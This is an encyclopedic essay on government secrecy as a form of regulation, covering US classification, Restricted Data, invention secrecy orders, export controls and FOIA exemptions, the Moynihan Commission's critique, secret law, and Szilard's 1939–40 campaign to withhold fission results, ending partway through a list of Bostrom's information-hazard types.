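# Secrecy as a Form of Regulation and Public Oversight of Powerful Technologies

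## How governments keep technical information secret

Government secrecy means withholding information under legal rules that punish disclosure. In the United States it covers military plans, diplomatic negotiations, the names of spies, and a good deal of science and engineering, such as how to build a nuclear weapon or jam a radar. In *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956), the sociologist Edward Shils defined secrecy as "the compulsory withholding of knowledge, reinforced by the prospect of ...", a definition that scholars and officials still use. He contrasted it with privacy, which is voluntary and which outsiders respect because they are content not to know. For example, a chemist who would rather not discuss her unfinished work is keeping it private, but the work is secret if she could go to prison for discussing it.

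The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, adopted Shils's definition in its 1997 report and argued that secrecy is best understood as a form of regulation. The commission said a secrecy system needs officials to decide what is secret and how to protect it, a way to limit access to trustworthy people who need to know, and punishment for people who disclose secrets. Weakness in one part tends to affect the others. If leakers are seldom punished, for example, agencies may compensate by classifying more information and vetting people more strictly.

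Technical information is knowledge of how a technology works, how to make it, or how someone could attack or misuse it. It differs from a secret about a plan or an intelligence source. People can change a plan after it leaks, and the plan is usually worth little to an enemy once the operation is over. A fact about physics or software stays true, many people besides enemies have a use for it, and a second laboratory can discover it without stealing anything. So a government that wants to keep technical information secret has to restrict people who never worked for it, and the five American instruments below vary greatly in how far they do this.

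### Classification by executive order

Classification is the formal marking of government information as secret. US presidents have set most of its rules by executive order. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009, still governed the system in September 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, cited it as authority in *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025). The office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes the three levels of classification. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls, produces or has someone produce for it, so it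 does not cover the work of a chemist doing research on her own account.

An original classifier makes the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. In fiscal year 2024, 1,661 officials in 19 agencies held this power: 694 of them up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and 4 for Confidential only. They record their decisions in classification guides. In derivative classification, other people with a clearance (official approval to see classified information) apply these guides to new documents or carry over the markings from old ones. Derivative classification accounts for nearly all the volume. The oversight office reported 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones for fiscal year 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one (Price 2017, *National Archives*). The 2024 report has no such count, so the older figures are useful mainly for scale.

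A badly written classification guide can do more damage than a single bad classification decision. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from three agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found all but one deficient in some required element. Three either lacked specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. The sample was small, as the Federation of American Scientists put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand when Obama signed his 2009 classification order. Spending is also hard to measure. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether spending had changed or only how agencies accounted for it.

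People who receive a clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they can lose their clearance and job if they break it. The threat of prison comes mainly from the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years for most unauthorised disclosures of national defence information and more for passing it to a foreign government. The act's wording also covers people without a clearance, including journalists, though it is unclear how far the First Amendment would allow prosecutors to go against them.

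The official who classifies a document sets a date or event for its release, normally no more than 25 years away. Exemptions can extend this to 50 or 75 years for some information, including key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. Someone with authorised access can challenge a classification. A member of the public can ask the agency to review a document and, after two refusals, appeal to an interagency panel. In fiscal year 2024 that panel decided 14 public appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 still waiting. Of the 33 documents in the 14 appeals, it released 26 in full or in part. That share is a poor estimate of how often classifiers are wrong in general, because the documents were old (one set concerned Laos in 1961) and requesters had pursued them for years.

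### Restricted Data

Nuclear information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page gives the law's definition, which covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. People call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. The definition applies no matter who produced the information. Read literally, it covers a bomb design that a student works out from library books. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the First Amendment allows that.

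Scientists might have resisted such a sweeping rule more a decade earlier. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* points to the Manhattan Project, where so many leading academics had worked under secrecy that peacetime controls seemed less strange to them.

*Communication of Restricted Data*, a section of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who holds such data "lawfully or unlawfully". Anyone who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison. Someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will have that effect faces up to ten years. Officials, contractors and other insiders who knowingly tell an unauthorised person commit a lesser offence, for which the Code sets a maximum fine of $12,500. The government can also ask a court to block a publication in advance.

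Restricted Data has no expiry date and stays secret until officials determine that publishing it would pose no undue risk. The U.S. Code requires them to review the question continuously. Requests and challenges go to the Energy Department, and the interagency panel that hears appeals about ordinary classified documents has no authority over them.

### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the government's wartime practice of ordering that certain inventions be kept secret (the economist Daniel Gross has studied how the orders issued during the world wars affected innovation). The act works through the patent office, which sees many inventions before the public does. Under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, in the U.S. Code, the office shows defence agencies private applications whose publication might harm national security. If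 an agency concludes that publication would cause such harm, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, even if the government has no stake in the invention.

A secrecy order covers the invention itself, in whatever form, and extends to other applications that disclose a significant part of it. *Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual, describes three types. The mildest aims to stop unlawful export and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technology within the United States. Another requires the owner to treat the application like any other classified document. The third, the general order, forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's written consent, although it often comes with a permit that loosens this restriction. The inventor must also tell any American in the country who knows about the invention that an order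 exists. If a foreign national knows about it, the inventor must not mention the order to that person and must report them to the patent office.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* section, anyone who knows an invention is under a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison or a $10,000 fine. The inventor may also lose the patent application and any claim for compensation. A secrecy order lasts one year, but the sponsoring agency can have it renewed every year without limit. War or a declared national emergency extends it automatically.

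An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the commissioner and then has 60 days from a refusal to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The patent attorney Steve Hansen complains in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that both steps stay inside the department and that going to court gets an inventor money at best. The amounts can be small. Two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page. "John Doe" orders, which cover purely private inventions, look vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge as censorship before publication, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of nobody who had brought one.

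The latest count, from Hansen in February 2026, is 6,543 orders in force. The most recent full breakdown is for fiscal year 2024, when the total was 6,471. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office data, shows that new orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in 2024, when the Navy and the Air Force accounted for 281 of them. Private inventors received none of the 2024 orders, compared with 25 orders in fiscal year 2023 and 18 in 2025. So the typical order covers military work in which the government was already involved, and orders on private inventors are rare. The subject matter of the inventions is harder to establish, because the government had not released its current criteria for imposing orders when the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the 2018 figures.

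### Export controls

Export controls first applied to goods but also cover technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of civilian items with military uses and the "technology" needed to develop, produce or use them. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons. Sending listed technology abroad, even by email, may require a licence, depending on the technology and its destination.

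When a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, US export rules treat this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". An engineer who explains a controlled chip-making process to an Iranian colleague needs the same licence she would need to send documents describing it to Iran, unless the colleague is a permanent US resident. The controls have a very large gap, because they mostly don't cover published information or basic research that the researchers intend to publish.

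The US Commerce Department normally publishes its export requirements as rules. It can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is-informed letter", which requires the company to get a licence to export a named item. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about two of its AI chips, and the public learned of it because Nvidia, as a listed company, had to tell its shareholders. In June 2026 an export-control letter extended this kind of unpublished rule-making to frontier AI.

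Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The controls last as long as the item stays on the list, or until the Commerce Department withdraws the letter. A company can appeal to an under secretary at the department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rules out most of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily get.

### Exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act

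The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, but agencies can refuse under nine exemptions. The three that matter most for technology are Exemption 1, for properly classified information; Exemption 3, for information protected by another statute, including Restricted Data and most export licence files; and Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential business information. Agencies sometimes decline to say whether a record exists if the answer itself would reveal a secret.

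The exemptions do not bind anyone outside the government, so a person who obtains the same information elsewhere can publish it unless another law forbids it. They also offer by far the best appeal process of the five. A refused requester can appeal to the head of the agency and then to a federal judge, who reviews the decision afresh, requires the agency to justify withholding the documents, and can read them in private. In national security cases, judges tend to defer to the agency's account of the harm from disclosure, which makes the appeal less useful.

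| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | Heaviest usual penalty | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Original classifiers, and clearance holders who apply their guides | Clearance holders; others through the Espionage Act | 10 years in prison; more for aiding a foreign government | Normally up to 25 years; exemptions to 50 or 75 | The agency, then an interagency panel |
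| Restricted Data | Congress, by definition; the Energy Department on release | Anyone who holds it | Life in prison | Until officials declassify it | Inside the Energy Department |
| Invention secrecy order | A defence agency, through the patent office | The inventor, the owner and others who know of the order | 2 years in prison, $10,000, loss of the patent | One year, renewable without limit | The commissioner, then the Secretary of Commerce |
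| Export controls | The Commerce Department; the State Department for weapons | Anyone sharing controlled technology abroad or with a foreign national | 20 years in prison, $1 million | While the listing or letter stands | A Commerce under secretary; little court review |
| Freedom of Information exemptions | The agency with the record | The agency | None for a requester who publishes | While the exemption applies | The agency head, then a federal court |

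### The United Kingdom

Britain has similar tools. Government policy sorts official information into Official, Secret and Top Secret. Officials and contractors face up to two years in prison for damaging disclosures under the Official Secrets Act 1989, and people who pass protected information to a foreign power face up to life under the National Security Act 2023. Under the Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office can forbid publication of an invention that might harm national security or public safety. The American statute does not include public safety as a ground. Britain and the United States have had an agreement on secret patents since 1953, and the USPTO lists Britain among 18 countries where an inventor under the mildest kind of American secrecy order may still apply for a patent.

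### Terms from artificial intelligence

In AI, most sensitive information originates inside companies. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable at a given time. Its weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine its output, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen, or do such harm itself.

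A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential and that the law protects from disclosure. Trade secrets don't fit neatly into either of Shils's two categories, because the company chooses to withhold its model weights or test results, yet an employee who steals them can go to prison for up to ten years. If the company gives the test results to a federal agency, Exemption 4 may let the agency refuse a request for them, and a separate criminal statute punishes an official who leaks them.

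## The view that secrecy is regulation the public cannot inspect

When a US agency limits what a factory may emit, it normally has to take comments on the proposed limit, publish the final one and defend it in court if the factory's owner sues. The Moynihan Commission argued that officials who classify information are also regulating people, but mostly escape these duties. The commission wrote in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that Americans know about over-regulation in other areas, but that with secrecy "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation".

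This argument came mostly from insiders. The Moynihan Commission's twelve members, including the conservative senator Jesse Helms and the former CIA director John Deutch, unanimously adopted its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997). They accepted that the government must hide the names of informants and information that could help terrorists. But they argued that officials who see a secrecy stamp on everything stop taking it seriously, so a government with fewer secrets would keep them better.

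### What citizens may do and what they may know

The Moynihan Commission wrote in a historical appendix that domestic regulation generally governs what a citizen may do, while regulation of foreign affairs generally governs what a citizen may know. Domestic rules usually start with an act of Congress, and an agency then fills in the details. Secrecy had a much weaker legal basis. The National Security Act of 1947 refers only briefly to protecting intelligence "sources and methods", and the commission thought a vast secrecy system had grown out of that phrase.

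Ordinary regulation was once hard to inspect as well. In his 1934 article "Government in Ignorance of the Law", the legal scholar Erwin Griswold complained that agencies were issuing rules "equivalent to law" that the public could not obtain. Congress passed the Federal Register Act a year later, and since 1936 a government gazette has carried new regulations. Moynihan gave Griswold much of the credit in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997). Lawyers still worried about the power of Roosevelt's new agencies, and in 1941 a committee under Dean Acheson, the future Secretary of State, proposed reforms that led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act requires agencies to publish their rules, let the public take part in making them, and follow uniform standards in formal hearings. It also lets courts review their actions in most cases.

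Secrecy stayed largely outside this system. The 1946 act excused any government function "requiring secrecy in the public interest", and its rulemaking procedures did not apply to military or foreign affairs. The Moynihan Commission's *A Culture of Secrecy* quotes the attorney general's 1947 manual on the act, which left each agency to decide for itself whether a function needed secrecy. The War Department, for instance, could keep its military organisation confidential but had to publish its procedures for the Army Corps of Engineers' civil works.

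Moynihan, in *Chairman's Foreword*, called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation, because "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated". He somewhat overstated how far it had escaped control. The Freedom of Information Act is an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and since 1974, when Congress overrode President Ford's veto, judges have been able to decide whether officials classified a document properly. But someone must first suspect that the document exists and request it, whereas a factory owner can look up the emissions limit.

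### Why officials might keep too many secrets

The commission drew on Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, to explain why secrecy grows. Harper's, in *Weber* (2009), prints the main passage in German and English. Weber accepted that some official work requires secrecy, but he thought officials hide their knowledge and intentions far more than that work requires, because doing so makes them harder to criticize. He wrote that bureaucracy invented the "official secret" and defends it fanatically. He also thought officials resist a parliament's attempts to gather its own expert knowledge, because a parliament is weaker when it is badly informed.

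*Official Secrets* (Healy, 2006) quotes another passage, in which Weber separates officials' technical knowledge from the facts and files they acquire by holding office. Weber associated official secrets with the files, so his theory is less useful for technology than Moynihan's use of it suggests. An official can gain a lot of power over Congress by hiding a memo about why the Navy chose a certain submarine, but probably much less by hiding the metallurgy of its hull.

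Moynihan also put the argument in economic terms. He wrote that agencies trade secrets for other secrets or for access, in a market where nobody knows what the secrets are really worth. Unclassified information may then look worthless. In the spring of 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans, found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro and gave the results to US agencies. A year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion in the hope of a popular revolt, which never came. Moynihan's guess, a plausible one, was that officials would have paid more attention to the survey if it had been classified.

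Simple caution could produce many of the same results. In the 1950s a House subcommittee under Representative John Moss found that officials faced discipline for failing to classify a real secret, but it could not find one who had been disciplined for classifying something that should have been public. Under these penalties, even an official with no interest in power would classify a document when in doubt. Punishing both mistakes would address that problem, whereas Weber's theory suggests taking the decision away from the agency.

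Some people who have worked with classified documents say that officials often use secrecy to hide embarrassment. Senator John Kerry took this view after serving on a committee that reviewed thousands of classified documents about missing prisoners of war. He thought at most a couple of hundred pages still needed to be secret. Erwin Griswold, as solicitor general in 1971, argued the government's case for stopping newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Nearly two decades later he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication, and that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment. But he made an exception for details of weapons systems, the kind of secret that matters most for technology.

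### Venona

One of Moynihan's examples was Venona, the US Army's project to decode more than 2,900 telegrams that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers sent between 1940 and 1948. Army codebreakers read the first one in December 1946, and the telegrams helped them identify Soviet agents inside the US government.

The American cipher clerk William Weisband told the Soviets about Venona in 1948, and Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, received summaries of the translations after he came to Washington in 1949. The Army and the FBI kept the project from the CIA until 1952 because they knew that Soviet agents had infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor. The American public heard nothing about it until the 1980s, and the National Security Agency began releasing the telegrams only in 1995.

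For more than thirty years, the secret kept Americans from learning something the Soviet government knew. Without seeing some of the best evidence, they argued about whether State Department official Alger Hiss and engineer Julius Rosenberg had been spies. Anti-communists suspected that the government was leaving spies in place, while critics of the loyalty investigations suspected that it was looking for scapegoats.

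Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who edited the official history of Venona, admit that the silence did political and social harm. But they call it "not illogical", because the United States was fighting in Korea and military leaders did not want to give up any advantage in codebreaking, even one that Moscow knew about. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy in 1950, but it is much harder to defend keeping the telegrams secret into the 1990s.

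Moynihan also wrote that nobody had told President Truman about Venona, but the evidence for this is weaker. Benson and Warner say only that Truman either never received a briefing or did not grasp its significance. Steven Aftergood's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (1999), a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Moynihan's book on secrecy, says Truman did receive some Venona information. The Federation of American Scientists, where Aftergood worked, has since described the book as highly original but with "significant conceptual flaws and factual errors". The point about the public doesn't depend on what Truman knew. Still, Venona was an intelligence source rather than a technology, so it is evidence about how long officials keep secrets but offers little evidence about whether they should publish weapon designs.

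### How many secrets there are

Officials made 21,871 original and 374,244 derivative Top Secret designations in 1995. Moynihan asked whether the government could have created some 400,000 secrets in one year, any of which would cause "exceptionally grave damage" if it got out. The question is effective, but he was counting each document as a new secret. An analyst who mentions the same spy satellite in fifty reports makes fifty derivative designations and creates no new secret. The 21,871 original designations are a better measure, and they still come to about sixty a day.

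The number of unnecessary secrets is even harder to establish. Blanton (2016), in *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, recalls that people who ran the classification system told the commission that 5 to 10 per cent of classification was excessive. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Ronald Reagan, put it at 90 per cent. Blanton, who directs a private archive of declassified documents, thinks McDaniel was right about historical records. For recent material he cites Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission, who said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. These are all impressions, and most come from people who had a stake in the answer or saw an unusual set of documents.

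Berlinski (2016), in *D.C. Confidential*, objects that nobody can say whether large-scale secrecy is necessary without knowing the secrets, and that anyone who could refute Moynihan would have to keep quiet. She is right that outsiders cannot check his claim that there is too much secrecy. But her objection also supports his claim that the public does not know the extent of this regulation, since voters cannot tell whether the excess is 5 or 90 per cent.

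Agencies also put control markings on information that is sensitive but does not qualify for classification, and the count does not include these restrictions. In 1971 a House subcommittee found 62 such markings, with no explicit basis in statute or executive order. The Moynihan Commission found more than 50 still in use about 25 years later.

### The law the commission wanted

Outside the nuclear field, the commission wrote, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". It wanted Congress to set the principles and proposed a statute with six sections:

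- Officials could classify information only if they could demonstrate a need to protect it for national security.
- The president would publish the procedures for classifying and declassifying in the Federal Register and take public comments.
- The standards for classification would weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and in cases of significant doubt officials would leave the information unclassified.
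- Secrets would expire after ten years unless the agency certified that they still needed protection, and after thirty unless release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity.
- Nothing in the statute would authorise officials to withhold information from Congress.
- A National Declassification Center would coordinate the release of old records.

The commission called declassification a form of deregulation. At the time, the government held over 1.5 billion pages of classified records that were more than 25 years old.

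A House committee had already recommended a classification statute in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*. Moynihan and Helms introduced their bill in May 1997, and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs approved it unanimously in July 1998. The Clinton White House then opposed it. Moynihan (1998), in *Government Secrecy Reform Act*, put the letter from Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, into the Congressional Record.

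Berger objected mainly to the requirement that officials weigh harm to security against the public interest. He feared that judges hearing freedom of information cases would do this weighing themselves and intrude on the president's constitutional authority. He also thought the ten-year limit unworkable, because officials properly set more than half of their original decisions to last longer. He believed that detailed written reasons for every decision would add paperwork and that a proposed appeals board of people from outside government was unnecessary.

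Three public-interest groups replied that no federal court would ever release national security information over the president's objection. They believed agencies obeyed the law because of the prospect of review, and pointed out that the CIA had released the total intelligence budget in 1997 only when it had to defend the secrecy in court. Representative Lee Hamilton, another member of the commission, thought Berger's changes would gut the bill and declared secrecy reform "dead" for that Congress. Moynihan (1999) tried again with *The Government Secrecy Reform Act*, which both party leaders in the Senate cosponsored, but the bill never became law.

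The declassification centre opened after about ten years, but it has little power over the agencies. Blanton says a single classified word can still hold back a whole document. Congress also created the Public Interest Declassification Board, which only gives advice and was still meeting in November 2026 (*PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*). In September 2026, Lauren Harper was still calling for reform in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, writing that administrations of both parties had exploited the system's failures.

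A statute would not necessarily have reduced secrecy. In the two years before Aftergood's review, the executive branch had declassified 400 million pages under an order from President Clinton. Congress, meanwhile, had voted against disclosing the total intelligence budget and had suspended the automatic declassification programme for several months. Aftergood also pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets, yet hundreds of millions of pages had piled up. Restricted Data has the firmest statutory basis of any kind of secret in the United States, and its rules are among the strictest. The CBS News report *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a 2026 Pentagon request for legislation that would let the defence secretary withhold some unclassified records.

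Leaving all classification decisions to the president carries risks even for people who favour secrecy. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a former official's warning that careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits and get people killed.

### Secret law

Moynihan's thesis covers both hidden facts and hidden rules, and later scholars have mostly found hidden rules more troubling. Christopher Kutz wrote *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) after the public learned of secret Justice Department opinions on torture and surveillance. He accepted that a particular law could be valid while secret, but not that a whole legal system could be. In his view, secret law damages more than accountability, because people rely on the law to understand their own position as citizens.

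In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), Dakota Rudesill found evidence of secret law in all three branches of the US government, including classified documents attached to congressional committee reports. He would tolerate some secret law under conditions such as telling the public that it exists, giving it an expiry date and never using it to create crimes. In *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), Elizabeth Goitein was more critical and traced the practice through Justice Department opinions, international agreements and the secret surveillance court's rulings.

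Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, distinguishes secrecy about deliberations, factual information, law and court proceedings, and argues that the justification differs for each. Private deliberation can improve a decision. James Madison thought the Constitutional Convention of 1787 would never have agreed on a constitution if its debates had been public, because delegates would have felt bound to defend their first opinions. But once officials settle on a rule, or on an interpretation that guides what they do, keeping it hidden makes it secret law. Donohue doubts that a legal system exists at all if it hides its law from the public.

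Donohue puts patent secrecy orders under information, along with classification. That is right for the invention itself, but the defence agencies also have unpublished criteria for imposing the orders. These criteria guide official decisions about private people, so by her own account of interpretation they look a good deal like secret law.

### Is it really regulation?

Most of the people whom classification directly restricts have agreed to it. They sign a nondisclosure agreement, receive training in the rules and can resign. An agency that keeps its own files secret seems more like a company with a confidentiality policy than a regulator. The commission offered a partial answer by quoting the researcher Harold Relyea's view that ideally "all information held by government belongs to the citizenry". This is a good argument for opening the files, but it changes the complaint from the government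 restricting citizens to the government withholding what belongs to them, and only the first describes regulation.

The rules for classification are also less hidden than Moynihan implied. Presidents have published their classification orders in the Federal Register since Truman's 1951 order. But the orders leave a lot open. Clinton's 1995 order defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which excludes very little. Officials also do not always follow the published text, so reading it can give a wrong idea of what they do. In September 1996 the commission's staff reviewed about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency and found that nearly every intelligence report still carried a marking that Clinton's order had abolished. The agency had put off reprogramming its computers to save money.

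Even someone who accepts the word "regulation" can reject the commission's conclusions. The vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest, agreed that secrecy is a form of regulation, but he argued in *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that some regulation is necessary and that a government that must lean one way should lean towards secrecy. Calling secrecy regulation does not settle how much of it there should be, but the comparison can show which protections are missing. It helps to ask four questions about each instrument: does it bind private people, do officials publish the rule, do they give reasons, and can the person appeal? An instrument that binds no private people is regulation only by analogy. The other three questions concern protections that a factory owner takes for granted.

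| Instrument | Binds private people? | Rule published? | Reasons? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Mainly those who agreed to it | The order, yes; many guides, no | Usually a category rather than an explanation | An interagency panel |
| Restricted Data | Yes, anyone | The definition, yes; detailed guidance, only partly | None needed, because the law applies automatically | Inside the Energy Department |
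| Invention secrecy order | Yes | The statute, yes; the agencies' criteria, no | The agency's conclusion that publication would cause harm | Inside the Commerce Department |
| Published export controls | Yes | Yes | Usually, with the rule | A Commerce under secretary; little court review |
| Is-informed letter | Yes, the company named | No | To the company, if at all | A Commerce under secretary; little court review |
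| Freedom of Information exemptions | No | Yes | The exemption, with more detail in court | A federal judge |

The is-informed letter comes closest to Moynihan's description. It creates a legal duty for a private company, and neither competitors nor the public need see it. Nvidia had to tell its shareholders about its 2022 letter, but a privately held chip designer might have said nothing. Published export controls are equally binding, but they are ordinary regulation because anyone can read them.

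Invention secrecy orders imposed on private inventors also fit the thesis literally, though they affect few people. Such an order stops an inventor from talking about her own idea, for reasons she may never learn, and no outside judge can lift it through the ordinary appeal.

The law on Restricted Data binds everyone in principle, and its definition of the term is public, but people may not be able to find out exactly what it covers. A physicist who works out something about weapons on her own can read that the law covers "design", but the guidance on which design facts remain secret may itself be classified.

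Classification and the Freedom of Information exemptions are different because they impose no duty on most citizens, who just don't receive the information. The Espionage Act might apply to a journalist who publishes a classified document, and its meaning is unclear even though anyone can read it. In a 158-page law review article in 1973, the legal scholars Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt tried to establish what the act forbids and concluded that they could not tell. For everyone else, calling secrecy regulation is an analogy, but a helpful one because it draws attention to decisions that officials make without publishing the guides they follow or explaining themselves.

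Moynihan's line about the citizen who does not know that he is being regulated also has a problem, because an inventor under a secrecy order does know, as does a company with a letter from the Commerce Department. The people who don't know are mostly those who owe no legal duty, such as a rival engineer who spends years on an invention that the government has already suppressed. She has suffered a loss, but nobody has ordered her to do anything. The line is closest to literally true for Restricted Data, which someone can produce without realising it, but even there the heaviest penalties require intent or reason to believe that disclosure would do harm.

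A new secrecy measure can start as ordinary classification and become regulation. In 2026, the White House ordered a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. A secret test like this is ordinary classification if officials use it only to inform themselves, but if a model must pass it before release, the test regulates private companies by a standard that the public cannot read.

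The commission's own proposals would have done little for the people whom secrecy regulates most directly. Its report set aside invention secrecy and export controls except where they protected government secrets. Moynihan's bills would have required public procedures, written reasons and an outside appeals board, but only for information that the executive branch owned, produced or controlled. A private inventor with a secrecy order, or a company with an export letter, would have gained none of these protections.

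## The view that some technical knowledge must be withheld

Even critics of secrecy such as Erwin Griswold tend to make an exception for weapons, and people who believe that some technical knowledge must stay secret start from that exception. Their best-known precedent is a campaign for secrecy that physicists ran before any government asked them to.

### Szilard's campaign, 1939–40

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began looking for a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atomic nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more nuclei, and so on, releasing enormous energy. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists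 with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien, and the patent made them suspect that Szilard wanted money.

Szilard was in New York when he learned of uranium fission in January 1939. He wanted physicists to keep secret their measurements of how many neutrons each fission released, because that number determined whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

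On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was vaguer and said mainly that a cable might follow if the New York physicists agreed on anything. No cable came, and in March the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

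The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to withhold the Columbia results. Fermi disagreed but deferred to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals not print them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

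Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing. He believed in open science, and his group could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They also needed to be first to win funding for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. And they had read that the Washington group's results were already in the American press. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from 1945, gives a letter in the *Physical Review* as the apparent reason for Joliot's decision, but Weart worked from the telegrams.

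On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Szilard had more success in keeping research secret in 1940. He withheld his own paper on a reactor made of uranium and carbon, and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but kept the figure secret after a senior colleague also asked. The US government did not intervene, and an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

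In June, two Berkeley physicists described the first step towards plutonium in print without seeing its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. The committee approved the papers it judged harmless and held back the rest. The withheld papers came out in 1946, according to APS News (2024), and even then the editor of the *Physical Review* expected some criticism.

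The American carbon measurement is the secret most likely to have affected the German programme. A natural-uranium reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. Weart says only that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

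His caution is justified, because the historian Mark Walker later found that German army officials had heard that impurities might explain the bad result, and chose heavy water because pure graphite would have cost too much. In 1942 the army also decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The secret probably made a German reactor less likely, but it is hard to believe that secrecy alone kept Hitler from a bomb.

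### Information hazards

Szilard judged papers one at a time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later offered a general vocabulary. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished many types, of which four matter most for technology:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
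- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Someone with the right training may need only the suggestion that bacteria grown in rising concentrations of an antibiotic will evolve resistance to it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. A government that talks constantly about its weakness against viruses tells its enemies which weapon to work on.
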